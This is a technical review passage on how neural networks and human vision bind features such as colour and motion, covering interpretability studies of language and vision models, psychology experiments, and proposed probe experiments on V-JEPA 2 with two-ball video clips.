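The reflexive route exists because attention in these models lets a token take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token for Tim therefore can't take in anything about tea, which makes it hard to find who loves tea by searching for a name marked with tea. Instead, the model copies a pointer to Tim into the token for tea. When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to Tim.

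The copied activations could have contained the word "pie" rather than a pointer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer, cod, did not appear in the first text. Copying at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying one layer later did. The earlier activations therefore held a pointer, which failed because the first text had no cod to point to, and the later ones held the answer.

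The mixture depends on the number of groups. As the number rose from 3 to 20 in a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, the positional route became steadily less reliable in the middle of the list. With 20 groups, it controlled the model's answers near the start and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of those in the middle. Many of the others were near the right place in the list but not exactly at it. Padding shorter lists to the same length did not have the same effect as adding groups, so the cause seems to be the number of groups, not the length of the text.

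The other two routes compensate for this because they single out one entity without favouring its neighbours. The model relies mostly on the reflexive route if the answer comes first in its group, as a person's name usually does, and mostly on the lexical route if the answer comes last. If the answer is in the middle of a group of three, the model uses both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the routes into a formula for the score that the model gives the i-th entity in the list:

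score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights fitted to the data. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Using only the exact position gave 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every entity as equally likely.

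The bell curve shows that "loosely bound" means the signal leads to the right part of the list but not reliably to the right pair. Tests with two or three pairs would hardly have revealed this, and a video with two balls might also be too easy a test.

In ordinary text, all three routes lead to the same entity. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional route agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the entity that both indicated. Because the routes are redundant, a model might still answer correctly after an ablation removes one of them.

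### The layers at which each token matters

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activations at individual layers of gemma-2-2b-it to find where binding information is located, and blocked attention between particular tokens to find how it moves. The model has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. A typical text puts a pen in Box A and a ball in Box Q and asks which box the ball is in. The entity tokens are the words for the objects and boxes in the statement, and the query token is "ball" in the question.

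| What happens | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Entity tokens hold the reflexive signal | 6–12 | 0.24–0.48 |
| The query token collects the reflexive pointer | 8–12 | 0.32–0.48 |
| The last token collects information from the query token | 11–16 | 0.44–0.64 |
| Entity tokens hold the positional and lexical signals | 12–19 | 0.48–0.76 |
| The last token holds what it needs to find the answer | 16–18 | 0.64–0.72 |

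Blocking attention from the last token to the query token at layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. Blocking attention to the word after it as well reduced accuracy to 8 per cent, so the model seems to store a partial copy of the query token's information at that word.

The reflexive signal appears earlier because the query token must retrieve the pointer from the statement before the last token can retrieve it from the query token. Blocking the first step at layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. In the lexical case, the query word is already what the model needs to look up, and blocking its attention to every entity token at every layer still left accuracy at 90 per cent.

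The signal may remain in an entity token until the last layer, even after one of these ranges ends. Editing the token before its range has no effect because the network has not yet written the signal there. Editing it after the range has no effect because the network has already copied the necessary information to other tokens. A falling probe curve is evidence that the information has become harder to read, whereas a falling intervention curve may only show that the network no longer uses the information at that token.

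### Several attributes for each entity

A ball in a video has a colour, a shape and a direction of motion, so a network has to keep track of both the object and the kind of feature. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with a similar structure. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Every city has two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, in the order in which the text introduces them:

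| | Birthplace (1) | Residence (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sean (1) | Phoenix [1, 1] | Perm [1, 2] |
| Jose (2) | Austin [2, 1] | Berlin [2, 2] |

A linear method could predict both numbers almost perfectly from the activations of the city's token, using only a few directions in activation space. When Dai and colleagues plotted the cities along the two main directions, the cities formed a grid, with one axis for the person and the other for the relation.

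The model also uses the grid. Dai and colleagues gave it the pair Sean and Perm as an example and asked for Jose's match, which is Berlin. When they moved Berlin's activation around the grid, the model's score for Berlin was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

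This is the best support for a middle-layer account in language models. In Llama-3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the grid was clearest at about layers 10 to 20 (0.32 to 0.65), peaking at or near layer 15 (0.48). Because the result concerns the attribute's own token, it is a better parallel for the patches of a moving ball than a result about the end of a question.

However, the evidence that middle layers are special comes only from decoding. In their main experiments steering the model from one cell to the next, Dai and colleagues edited only layers 10 to 20, so these experiments cannot show that other layers matter less. The grid again numbers people and relations by their order in the text, so some of what the method decodes could be order alone, as with the apples and boxes.

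### Binding in the first layer

A network can use a binding ID before it is halfway through its computation. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small 12-layer transformers on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens instead of real words and changed the pairings in every sequence, so the model could not learn the answers in advance.

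To find the attention heads that retrieve the ID, they compared two sequences with the same answer:

- Alice friendly Bob tall Alice
- Bob tall Alice friendly Alice

They copied the output of a single head at the last token from the first sequence to the second. If the head carried the word "friendly", the answer would stay the same. If it carried the ID of the first pair, the answer would change to "tall", because Bob's pair comes first in the second sequence. This effect was concentrated in two heads in layer 0 (relative depth 0). The heads that then retrieved the attribute were mostly in layers 2 to 6 (relative depth 0.18 to 0.55).

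The first layer can probably do this because the task is simple. The two pairs always occupy the same places, and the input already includes each token's position. A head in layer 0 only has to find the earlier copy of "Alice" and pick up its position, which can serve as an ID. Longer texts need more processing before binding. In their earlier paper on the ordering code, Dai and colleagues relate their result to a proposal that the early layers of language models assemble words from fragments, the middle layers build up features, and the late layers turn these into a prediction of the next token. On this view, the depth of binding depends on how much processing has to come before it. A vision model has to work out which patches make up a ball, so its binding could come later than in Li and Webb's models even if there is nothing special about the middle layers.

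They mainly asked what makes such mechanisms develop. They measured the flip rate, or how often swapping the IDs changed the answer to the other entity's attribute. It was 23 per cent in models trained with a vocabulary of 5 tokens and close to 100 per cent in models trained with larger vocabularies. It was also 100 per cent in a network without attention, so the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the architecture. This fits Uselis and colleagues' finding that small transformers had to be trained on many combinations of features before they could recognise new combinations.

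A model can also give the right answers without using an abstract code. In a related task, Li and Webb trained models to continue sequences in the pattern ABA or ABB. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models generalised to new sequences, but an edit that should have swapped the two patterns worked only 5 per cent of the time. The edit began to work after much longer training. Good performance on scenes with several objects would therefore be weak evidence about how a vision model binds their features.

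The pattern task also shows that, near the output, the network replaces such a code with the token it is about to produce. Li and Webb trained linear probes at the last token on one pattern and tested them on the other, where a probe for a token's role (A or B) and a probe for the right answer would give opposite results. Up to layer 4 (relative depth 0.36), the probes tracked the role perfectly. From layer 7 (0.64), they tracked only the answer.

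### Position IDs in vision-language models

A vision-language model connects a vision encoder to a language model, which receives the encoder's output for each image patch along with the words of a prompt. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) argue in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* that these models bind features with position IDs, which mark where an object is in the image regardless of what it looks like. Some attention heads compute the position ID of the object that the answer concerns, and others use it to retrieve that object's features from the image. Assouel et al. also trace cases where the models mix up different objects' features to failures in these mechanisms.

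The position ID indexes places in an image, much as the ordering code indexes places in a list. It also resembles the addresses in DINOv2, where patches of one object attend to the same region. Like spatial slots, this kind of index works better for still images than for a moving ball, which would need an index that followed the ball from frame to frame or recorded its path.

These models also complicate the idea of intermediate depth. If the language model retrieves an object's colour from that object's patches, the vision encoder's output, at a relative depth of 1, must still have that colour at the right location, which agrees with the probe results for the last-layer patches of DINOv2-Large. But the encoder's last layer is an early stage of the whole system, so a relative depth means little here unless we specify the network.

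### Writing, moving and reading

These experiments separate writing, moving and reading binding information. A network writes the information when it adds a mark to the tokens of an entity and its attribute, moves it when attention carries the mark to another token, and reads it when it uses the mark to retrieve the attribute. In gemma-2-2b-it, the reflexive signal matters in the entity tokens from a relative depth of 0.24 and reaches the last token by about 0.64. The model retrieves the answer shortly after 0.72.

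"Most tightly bound" could refer to any of these stages. In an experiment on the entity tokens in gemma-2-2b-it, the peak would be between 0.24 and 0.48 for the reflexive signal and between 0.48 and 0.76 for the other two. In an experiment on the last token, it would be at about 0.7. All of these results would be correct, so a claim about the depth of binding must include which token was tested and whether the information only has to be present there or the network has to use it.

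In the large language models Llama-2, Llama-3 and gemma-2-2b-it, the layers where binding information is clearest or has the most effect are all broadly in the middle, between relative depths of 0.23 and 0.76. The depth varies within that range, since the ordering code has its greatest effect at 0.26 and the grid is clearest at 0.48. Li and Webb's small transformers retrieve the ID in their first layer, which is outside the range.

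The decline near the output is harder to extend to video. At the last token, a language model only has to predict the next word, so once it has retrieved "tall" it can discard the information it used. V-JEPA 2's encoder has no equivalent final step, because much of what it encodes would be read later, by the predictor. So if the encoder's last layers lost the link between red and leftward motion, the reason would not be that the network had finished using it.

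## Feature binding in human vision and the comparison with networks

People usually see at once which colour belongs to which shape, but psychologists can design displays that make them pair colours with the wrong shapes. These errors are the main behavioural evidence about how human vision binds features. If the brain bound features most tightly at a middle stage of visual processing and more loosely later, that would be some reason to expect the same of networks, although networks may bind features differently.

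### Searching for a green T

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers simple features, such as colours, orientations and directions of movement, automatically and across the whole scene at once. In their theory, joining these features requires focused attention, which works on one location at a time. Attention in a transformer works differently because every patch can draw on every other patch at the same time.

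They tested the theory with visual search. Six people looked at displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters and pressed a key to report whether a target was present. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, the target was a green T, which people could not identify by colour or shape alone. In the other, it was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature was enough to identify it.

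| Target | Extra time per letter, target present | Extra time per letter, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |
| Blue letter or S | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |

At these rates, finding the target among 30 letters takes about 1.26 seconds for the green T and 0.54 seconds for the blue letter or S. The times for the green T rose almost linearly with the number of letters, and a little under half as steeply when the target was present as when it was absent. People would produce this pattern if they checked the letters one by one and stopped at the target, which on average they would reach about halfway through.

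When the green T was the only letter on display, people responded to it in 422 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the S and 446 for the blue letter, so it was not simply harder to recognise. A single letter has no other letter to exchange features with, and for the same reason a video of one ball cannot test binding.

Treisman and Gelade also considered whether the green T was hard to find because it resembled both kinds of distractor. They asked people to find a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. The ellipse also resembled both kinds of distractor, but finding it didn't require binding features. This search was slower on average than the search for the green T, but the times levelled off as the displays grew. Similarity alone therefore doesn't seem to make people check items one at a time.

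Schneegans and Bays (2018) point out in *New perspectives on binding in visual working memory* that later research challenged the sharp division between fast search for features and slow search for conjunctions. The effect of practice is also in dispute. Two of Treisman and Gelade's participants completed 1,664 trials with the green T and still seemed to search letter by letter. But at a symposium organised by Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik (2026), *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, Peter Tse and colleagues reported that training flattened the slopes until conjunction search resembled feature search. The improvement carried over to new locations and sizes, and even to other conjunctions. If practice changes how people bind a pair of features, it may also change the stage at which they do it.

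### When features join the wrong object

If attention joins features, people who cannot attend to each object in turn should sometimes join features wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt, in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted in 2012), give the example of someone who looks at a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase and sees a green rose, a red vase and grey leaves.

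*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of their experiments. Participants briefly saw a row of three coloured letters between black digits. They had to report the digits first, which drew attention away from the letters, and then say whether a target, such as a red N, had appeared.

| Display | Example | "Target present" responses |
|---|---|---|
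| Contains the target | Red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Contains its features, on different letters | Green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
| Lacks one of its features | Green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

In the last kind of display, a false alarm requires misperceiving a feature, such as seeing green as red. The extra 13 percentage points in the middle row are therefore evidence that people sometimes joined the red of the X to the N.

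The first two examples contain the same features, so someone who registered only the features would say "present" equally often for both. If the two displays were equally likely, "present" responses at rates of 68 and 35 per cent would provide only 0.08 bits of information about which one had appeared, out of a possible 1 bit. The participants' visual systems may have held more information, since a yes-or-no answer after a second task can lose some of it.

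The role of attention in these errors is less certain than their existence. Treisman and Schmidt found that illusory conjunctions outnumbered misperceived features only when people's attention was under load. *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?* objects that the two conditions also differed in how long the display lasted, how uncertain people were about locations, and how soon they could report what they saw. Some of the errors could therefore have arisen in memory.

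Prinzmetal tested whether people are more likely to join features that are close together or features that belong to the same group. He briefly showed 12 people two lines of circles and asked whether any circle contained a plus sign. On some trials, one circle contained a vertical stroke and another a horizontal stroke, which could combine into an illusory plus. People reported a plus on 22 per cent of these trials if both circles were in the same line, and 15 per cent if they were in different lines, although the distance between the strokes was the same. When the two strokes had the same orientation and so could not make a plus, people reported one on 7 and 5 per cent of trials, respectively.

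How people group a display therefore affects which features they join, so at least some grouping must happen before binding is complete. This is a reason to expect object grouping and feature assignment to be related in networks too, though they may peak at different layers.

Evidence also comes from Balint's syndrome, which usually follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain and makes it hard to locate objects or to see more than one at a time. According to a biographical chapter on Treisman from the Society for Neuroscience, her theory explains the syndrome's symptoms. If binding depends on attention to locations, people who have lost much of their sense of location should mix up features even when they have plenty of time to look.

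At the 2026 symposium, Karakose-Akbiyik and Caramazza described DH, a patient with neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side. DH could report the colour, orientation and location of shapes on the left half of objects but was unaware of the shapes themselves, which shows that some features can remain available without awareness of the shape that has them.

### Object files

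The visual system has to keep an object's features together after attention moves on. In 1992, Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed that it opens an "object file" for each of a few objects. In *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, Quilty-Dunn describes these files as representations that follow an object through space and time and store its features. A file for the red ball would keep red and moving left together as the ball crossed the screen. Like a binding ID, the file identifies an object independently of its features, so it can continue to represent the same object when the colour or direction changes.

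Schneegans and Bays regard the object file as mainly a metaphor, because it specifies no mechanism for binding and no way for neurons to implement one. They also review evidence that people can forget one feature of an object and still remember another. When people reported both the colour and the orientation of a remembered item, large errors in one were mostly independent of large errors in the other. If people remembered or forgot each object file as a whole, the two kinds of error would tend to occur together.

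People remember features better when the features belong to fewer objects. But one study in the review found that this benefit depended on whether the objects' locations were relevant to the task, and concluded that it comes mainly from the features sharing a location, which would help less with a moving ball.

Quilty-Dunn argues that vision binds features in more than one way. An object file for a red square has separate components for red and for square, and attributes both to the same object. Each part of an image-like representation stands for a place in the scene and represents the colour and texture there together, with no separate component for the object. Vision transformers could have counterparts of both, since a patch's activations can hold several features of one place, and marks like binding IDs could link patches across the image. The two forms might well peak at different depths.

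### How neurons might bind features

*Beyond binding* (Scholte and de Haan, 2025) reviews the main proposals for how neurons could bind features. In the simplest, some neurons respond only to a particular combination of features because they receive input from neurons for each feature. This would explain why people bind familiar combinations faster and can recognise common ones without attention. The objection is that there are far too many combinations for each to have its own neuron, and the same objection applies to giving each combination its own unit in a network.

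Another proposal, prominent since the 1990s, is that neurons for the features of one object fire in synchrony, at 30 to 70 cycles per second. The neurons for red and leftward motion would fire together, and those for blue and rightward motion would fire together at other moments. This code could link any features without a dedicated neuron for each combination.

Scholte and de Haan say that recent evidence has largely refuted the synchrony theory. Synchrony at these frequencies is too weak to link neurons in different brain regions, or even neurons more than a few millimetres apart in the same region. Cortical neurons also respond equally well whether their inputs arrive together or spread over as much as 100 milliseconds, which is three to seven cycles of the proposed rhythm. A neuron that adds up its inputs over this period would mix signals from both balls. Synchrony could also only label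 features that belong together, so another mechanism would first have to determine which features those are.

The third proposal, which the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema defends, is that the brain binds features by making neurons fire more strongly. When someone attends to the red ball, the neurons for its colour, shape and motion all increase their firing. The increase spreads through feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones, and through horizontal connections within an area. The proposal correctly predicts that attending to one feature of an object also enhances its other features.

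Enhanced firing binds only one object at a time. With two balls, the brain could pair the remaining colour with the remaining direction by elimination. With three, the two unattended balls would still be ambiguous, so the brain would have to attend to them in turn and store the results.

These proposals differ in how well they apply to networks. A transformer can have units for combinations of features, and it could in principle represent one object with larger activations than the other objects. But its activations for a given input are fixed numbers with no timing, so synchrony has no direct counterpart in the models discussed here.

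### Whether the brain has a binding problem

Scholte and de Haan argue that the binding problem may be an artefact of the assumption that separate brain areas process colour, shape and motion. They present several kinds of evidence against this assumption. In the visual cortex of ferrets, the same populations of neurons respond to different combinations of orientation, length, direction and speed. Patient L.M., the classic case of motion blindness after brain damage, also had trouble with some two-dimensional shapes and with copying complex figures, and she could still detect slower movements.

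Their own study tested more than 300 stroke patients on eight features, including colour and motion. It found no consistent relationship between losing perception of a feature and damage to the brain area thought to process it. It did find the well-established link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions of the visual field, so its methods could detect at least some effects of damage location.

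They propose instead that the visual cortex represents patterns that occur together in nature. The neurons that respond to an apple's roundness, redness and smoothness fire together because those features often appear together, and no separate mechanism has to join them. In their view, illusory conjunctions occur when experimenters briefly present arbitrary combinations of features that violate these regularities. They also claim that deep neural networks don't have a binding problem because the networks never separate features.

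The same journal has since published a two-page comment, *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2025), which lists object-based attention among its topics. This kind of attention is hard to explain without binding, because to attend to a whole object, the brain needs some representation of which features and places belong to it. That is true whether or not different areas process different features.

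The binding problem could also arise within a single brain area. If the area only added up its responses to colours and shapes, it would lose the information about which colour went with which shape, just as two separate areas would. Evidence that individual areas process several features removes one reason to expect a binding problem, but it doesn't show how the brain keeps track of the pairings.

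The claim about networks is too strong. CLIP, for example, failed at a search much like the one for the green T when it had to compare images with captions. Scholte and de Haan themselves accept that deep networks have a related weakness, which is that the networks can't maintain stable representations of temporarily hidden objects. Results from video models weaken that generalisation, since probes on V-JEPA 2 can detect when an object changes shape or vanishes while behind a screen.

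Natural regularities also help less with velocity than with colour and shape. Redness and roundness go together in apples, but a ball's colour is almost useless for predicting which way it is rolling. Even if Scholte and de Haan are right about most of what people see, a network or a brain would still need some way to represent which ball is moving left.

### Colour, form and motion in the cortex

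Taylor and Xu, who found that joint coding of colour and form rises with depth in convolutional networks, have also studied it in people. At Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik's symposium, they reported that they could detect both colour and form from brain scans in almost every region of the ventral pathway, which runs from early visual areas towards areas that help recognise objects. The exception was a colour-sensitive region in front of V4, an area known for its responses to colour.

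Colour and form shared the same regions, but the activity there mostly represented them independently. It generally revealed which colours and forms people were seeing, but not how they were combined. These results support Scholte and de Haan's view of the anatomy but not their view that features remain joined throughout. They also give no sign that binding peaks in the middle of the ventral pathway.

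These results can't rule out tight binding, because a brain scan averages over many neurons and could miss a code in which individual neurons respond to particular combinations. A representation can also bind features perfectly while the relations among colours stay the same for every shape, as in the tensor product code.

*Early visual areas store information about feature bindings in working memory* (Zier, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used a design much closer to the two balls. Participants memorised two objects, each with a colour (blue, yellow or pink) and a direction of motion (left, right or down). The researchers compared trials with the same features but the opposite pairing, such as blue moving left and pink moving right versus blue moving right and pink moving left.

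During the memory delay, activity in the visual cortex distinguished the two pairings. Zier and colleagues conclude that early visual areas can retain both individual features and their pairing. They call the finding, which comes from an analysis of 10 of the 20 participants, preliminary. If it holds up, it will be the most direct human evidence about binding colour to motion, though it concerns an early part of the hierarchy rather than the middle. However, other brain areas might have worked out the pairing and sent it to the early areas through feedback. The result also does not show whether later areas hold the pairing more or less strongly.

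Other scans suggest that correct binding involves coordinated activity in distant brain regions. Ana Chica and colleagues told the symposium that activity in the occipital, parietal and frontal lobes was more closely coupled when people combined colours and shapes correctly than when they made errors. Early responses in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, were stronger when people made errors. Recordings of brain rhythms also showed that correct answers came with more power in the alpha and beta bands, which are slower than the rhythms in the synchrony theory. Chica and colleagues relate this extra power partly to preparation and to suppressing distractions, so it may reflect conditions that help people bind rather than the binding itself.

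### Same-object judgements in people and transformers

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared people with networks on object grouping. In the experiment, 72 students viewed photographs with two dots on them and judged whether the dots were on the same object. The final analysis used 255 photographs in four versions each, with the dots on the same object or different ones, and close together or far apart. Each student saw only one version of each photograph and had to keep looking at the central dot.

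The students were right 90 per cent of the time, and were faster when the dots were on the same object. A greater distance between the dots slowed them down in those cases but had little effect when the dots were on different objects. They also took longer when, for example, the dots lay on parts with different textures or the photograph contained several objects of the same category.

For each network, Adeli and colleagues took the last-layer (relative depth 1) activations of the two patches under the dots. They trained a small neural network on about 30,000 other examples to predict whether the patches belonged to the same object. They then trained another to predict the students' average reaction times and tested it on trials left out of its training.

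| Model | Accuracy at judging same or different | Reaction-time score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| MAE | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| DINO (the original version) | 76.5% | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer (ImageNet-1K) | 70.6% | 0.59 |
| Supervised convolutional network (ImageNet-1K) | 60.0% | 0.47 |

The reaction-time score is the correlation between predicted and actual times, divided by 0.42, the correlation between the average times of two halves of the students. A score of 1 therefore means that a model predicts one half's average times as well as the other half's do. A model with a score of 1 could still improve, because each half's averages contain noise. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a model that knew the true average for every trial would have a correlation of about √0.42, or 0.65, with half of the students. DINOv3's correlation before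 the division was 0.35, a little over half of that.

Still, DINOv3 captures much of what makes grouping hard for people. Its predicted times reproduced both the advantage for dots on the same object and the effect of distance between those dots. Singal's probes similarly became less confident that two patches shared an object as the distance between them grew. These results show similar patterns of difficulty, but people and transformers could still use different processes to group the patches.

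Adeli and colleagues also measured grouping at all 12 layers of DINOv3-Base. They ranked the patches of a photograph by how similar their activations were to those of the patch under the central dot, and checked whether patches of the same object came first. Deeper layers did progressively better, without a peak in the middle. However, a layer could do well by recognising categories, as it could on the overall accuracy of Li and colleagues' probe. *Objects as Addresses* ruled out that possibility and found that similarity was a poor guide to which patches belonged to the same object.

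DINOv3's training may also contribute to its strong last layer, because it explicitly preserves the similarities between patches. To test whether these similarities matter, Adeli and colleagues retrained the last layer of two supervised transformers to match DINOv3's patch similarities. The models' reaction-time scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70, whereas matching only DINOv3's summary token brought no improvement. Since only the last layer changed, the layer before it must already have contained the information behind the improvement. The original last layer had not put that information in a form that the small network could read as well.

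### Comparing layers with brain areas

Video models give some support to the idea that middle layers correspond to a middle stage of human vision. Joseph and colleagues found that direction becomes readable later than speed in these models. This resembles the visual cortex, where early recordings found direction-selective neurons concentrated in MT, an area beyond the first stages of cortical processing.

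The match between the visual cortex and the network is loose. Scholte and de Haan cite evidence from ferrets that neurons once classified as responding to orientation also respond to particular combinations of direction and speed. Zier and colleagues decoded remembered directions from early visual areas in people. Direction therefore seems to be present in the early cortex, whereas it seems largely absent from the early layers of V-JEPA 2. Even a perfect match would not show when direction becomes attached to a ball, because it would concern only when direction becomes available.

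Another possible parallel involves the brain's two visual pathways. In the standard account, the ventral pathway recognises what an object is, while the dorsal pathway deals with where it is and how to act on it. When Li and colleagues' probe treated separate red cars as one object in the later layers of DINOv2, those layers behaved a little like a ventral pathway without a dorsal one. But the brain has both pathways at once, so it can track an object's location while identifying it. The brain's counterpart of a middle layer that holds both kinds of information might be an exchange between the pathways rather than an area halfway along either.

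Simulations by Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han, presented at the same symposium, suggest that keeping the pathways separate helps. Networks with one pathway for identity and another for location learned faster and were more accurate than networks with a single pathway, and the advantage grew with the number of objects. When an object's attributes were independent of each other, location was always the best one for binding the rest together. This supports a role for location in binding but doesn't favour any particular depth.

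The biggest problem with the analogy is that signals in the brain can return to an area they have already passed through. Scholte and de Haan say that people can detect objects in natural scenes within about 100 milliseconds, mostly through one-way processing. Harder tasks, such as separating an object from its background or dealing with one that is partly hidden, also need feedback and other recurrent connections. If binding is one of those tasks, an early area could represent the features separately at first and their pairing a moment later.

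Suppose signals pass from area 1 to area 2, back to area 1, and then to area 2 again. A network without feedback would need four layers to carry out the same steps, and its third layer would correspond to area 1 at a later time. A peak at that layer, at a relative depth of 0.67, would be evidence for binding in an early area after feedback. Comparing layers with successive moments in the brain's response may therefore be more useful than comparing them with areas. V-JEPA 2 receives the whole clip at its first layer, so these moments are not the same as the frames of a video.

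None of the human findings implies that binding peaks in the middle of the visual hierarchy. Feature integration theory says that features are registered first and then bound, which would explain a rise in binding but not a later decline. One brain-scan result points to early areas and another to cooperation across the brain, while the ventral pathway codes features mostly independently throughout.

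The closest human parallel to a rise and fall in binding comes from memory. Treisman and Gelade suggest that features joined by attention may "float free" again as a memory decays or something interferes with it. This happens through forgetting after the object has been perceived, and the layers of V-JEPA 2 involve no such delay. If its last layers bind velocity more loosely than its middle layers, the computations between them must be the cause.

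## Experiments that would test the claim

A direct test of the conjecture needs clips in which two objects swap velocities and nothing else changes. The two-ball videos, network edits and human experiment described below are proposals. Recent studies have run parts of them on still images or single objects, and their results show where the designs could go wrong.

### Clips that differ only in which ball moves which way

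Each clip shows a red ball and a blue ball rolling along parallel lanes, seen from above. Each ball can move left or right, which gives four kinds of clip:

| Clip | Red ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | Left | Left |
| Both right | Right | Right |
| Red left | Left | Right |
| Blue left | Right | Left |

The "red left" and "blue left" clips contain the same four features and differ only in which color goes with which direction, so telling them apart takes 1 bit of conditional binding information. The "both left" and "both right" clips differ in their features, so they test whether direction is readable at all. Huang and colleagues allow for motion features, such as "velocity=3m/s", but they measured binding only in still images.

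Playing a clip backwards turns "both left" into "both right" and "red left" into "blue left". Each pair can therefore consist of the same frames in opposite orders, so that it is impossible to tell from a single frame which clip it came from. The single-ball method that Joseph and colleagues used suits this well because their balls roll without friction at constant speed under an overhead camera, so a reversed clip obeys the same physics. As a check, researchers could shuffle the frames of both clips at random. A probe that still scored above 50 per cent would be relying on an error in the set-up.

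For V-JEPA 2, a clip could have 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Balls 32 pixels wide would cover about four patches each, and at 4 pixels per frame they would travel 60 pixels. Placing the lanes 80 pixels apart would stop the balls from overlapping or sharing a patch.

The red ball should be in the upper lane in half of the clips and in the lower lane in the rest. To see why, let p be 1 if the red ball is in the upper lane and −1 if it is in the lower one. Let q be 1 if the upper ball moves left and −1 if it moves right. When the balls move in opposite directions, the red ball moves left exactly when

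p × q = 1

If the red ball were always in the upper lane, p would never change and a probe could find the answer from q alone, without using colour. When the lanes are balanced, a layer that records p and q separately still contains the full bit, but a linear probe cannot extract it, for the same reason that it fails on the matrix code. A quadratic probe can extract it by multiplying p by q. So if the quadratic probe did well and the linear probe did badly, the layer would probably have linked colour and direction to places but not yet to each other.

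An easier test with the same clips is to find the lane with the leftward ball, whatever its colour. Chung and Kim similarly tested spatial arrangement separately from binding.

The closest published design uses still images. For *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) made 9,366 pairs of images, each showing a small target among 10 to 50 other objects. Between the two images in a pair, the target swapped colour, shape or both with another object, while the positions, sizes and total number of each colour and shape stayed the same. The probes had to predict the target's colour and shape, and a pair counted as correct only if the predictions for both images were right.

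| What the probe receives | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| A summary of the whole image | At most 3.5% |
| A weighted average of patches, with learned weights | 93.5% |
| The average of the target's own patches | 99.3% |
| Chance | 2.8% |

All the activations came from the last layer (relative depth 1) of SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images, so the study does not show how binding changes with depth. The target was 14 pixels wide, roughly the size of a patch, so its colour and shape were in nearly the same place from the start. Direction of motion is harder because the network has to compare different moments before it has a direction to bind.

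### Three measurements at every layer

Researchers would make three measurements at each of V-JEPA 2 Large's 24 layers:

- **Directions:** how well a probe separates "both left" from "both right".
- **Owners:** how well a probe separates "red left" from "blue left".
- **Own-patch advantage:** how much more a probe learns about the red ball's direction from the red ball's patches than from the blue ball's patches or the background, whichever of those is more informative. The same test applies to the blue ball.

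The own-patch test has to use all four kinds of clip. In the exchanged clips, the balls always move in opposite directions, so if the test used only those, a probe could decode the red ball's direction from the blue ball's. The background patches should be as far from the red ball as the blue ball is, because distance affects what information a patch contains about an object.

Probes for directions and owners should read selected patches rather than the average of all patches. Michalkiewicz and colleagues point out that if a change affects M of the N patches, averaging all of them shrinks it to M/N of its size. In their images, whole-image summaries varied 7 to 15 times more with irrelevant objects than with the relevant change. A ball that covers 4 of the 196 patches in each time step would contribute about 2 per cent of the average.

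A probe that chooses its own patches has to find the red ball, presumably by its colour. If colour became harder to read in late layers, the owner score would fall even if each direction stayed with its ball. The own-patch measurement avoids this problem because the researchers supply each ball's location.

A set of 2,000 layouts, with different lanes, paths and speeds, would give 16,000 clips, since each layout has two arrangements of the colours and four combinations of directions. All eight clips of a layout should go into the same data split, with perhaps 500 layouts reserved for testing, enough to estimate each accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues had 392 constant-speed videos, which would be too few here because quadratic probes have many more weights to fit than linear ones.

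The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measurements would work together. Each entry gives a probe's accuracy and how much information, out of 1 bit, a well-calibrated probe with that accuracy would recover.

| Layer (relative depth) | Directions | Owners | Red's direction, from red's patches | From blue's patches | From the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.17) | 65%, 0.07 bits | 55%, 0.01 bits | 60%, 0.03 bits | 50%, 0 bits | 50%, 0 bits |
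| 12 (0.52) | 97%, 0.81 bits | 90%, 0.53 bits | 95%, 0.71 bits | 70%, 0.12 bits | 65%, 0.07 bits |
| 22 (0.96) | 95%, 0.71 bits | 70%, 0.12 bits | 80%, 0.28 bits | 75%, 0.19 bits | 75%, 0.19 bits |

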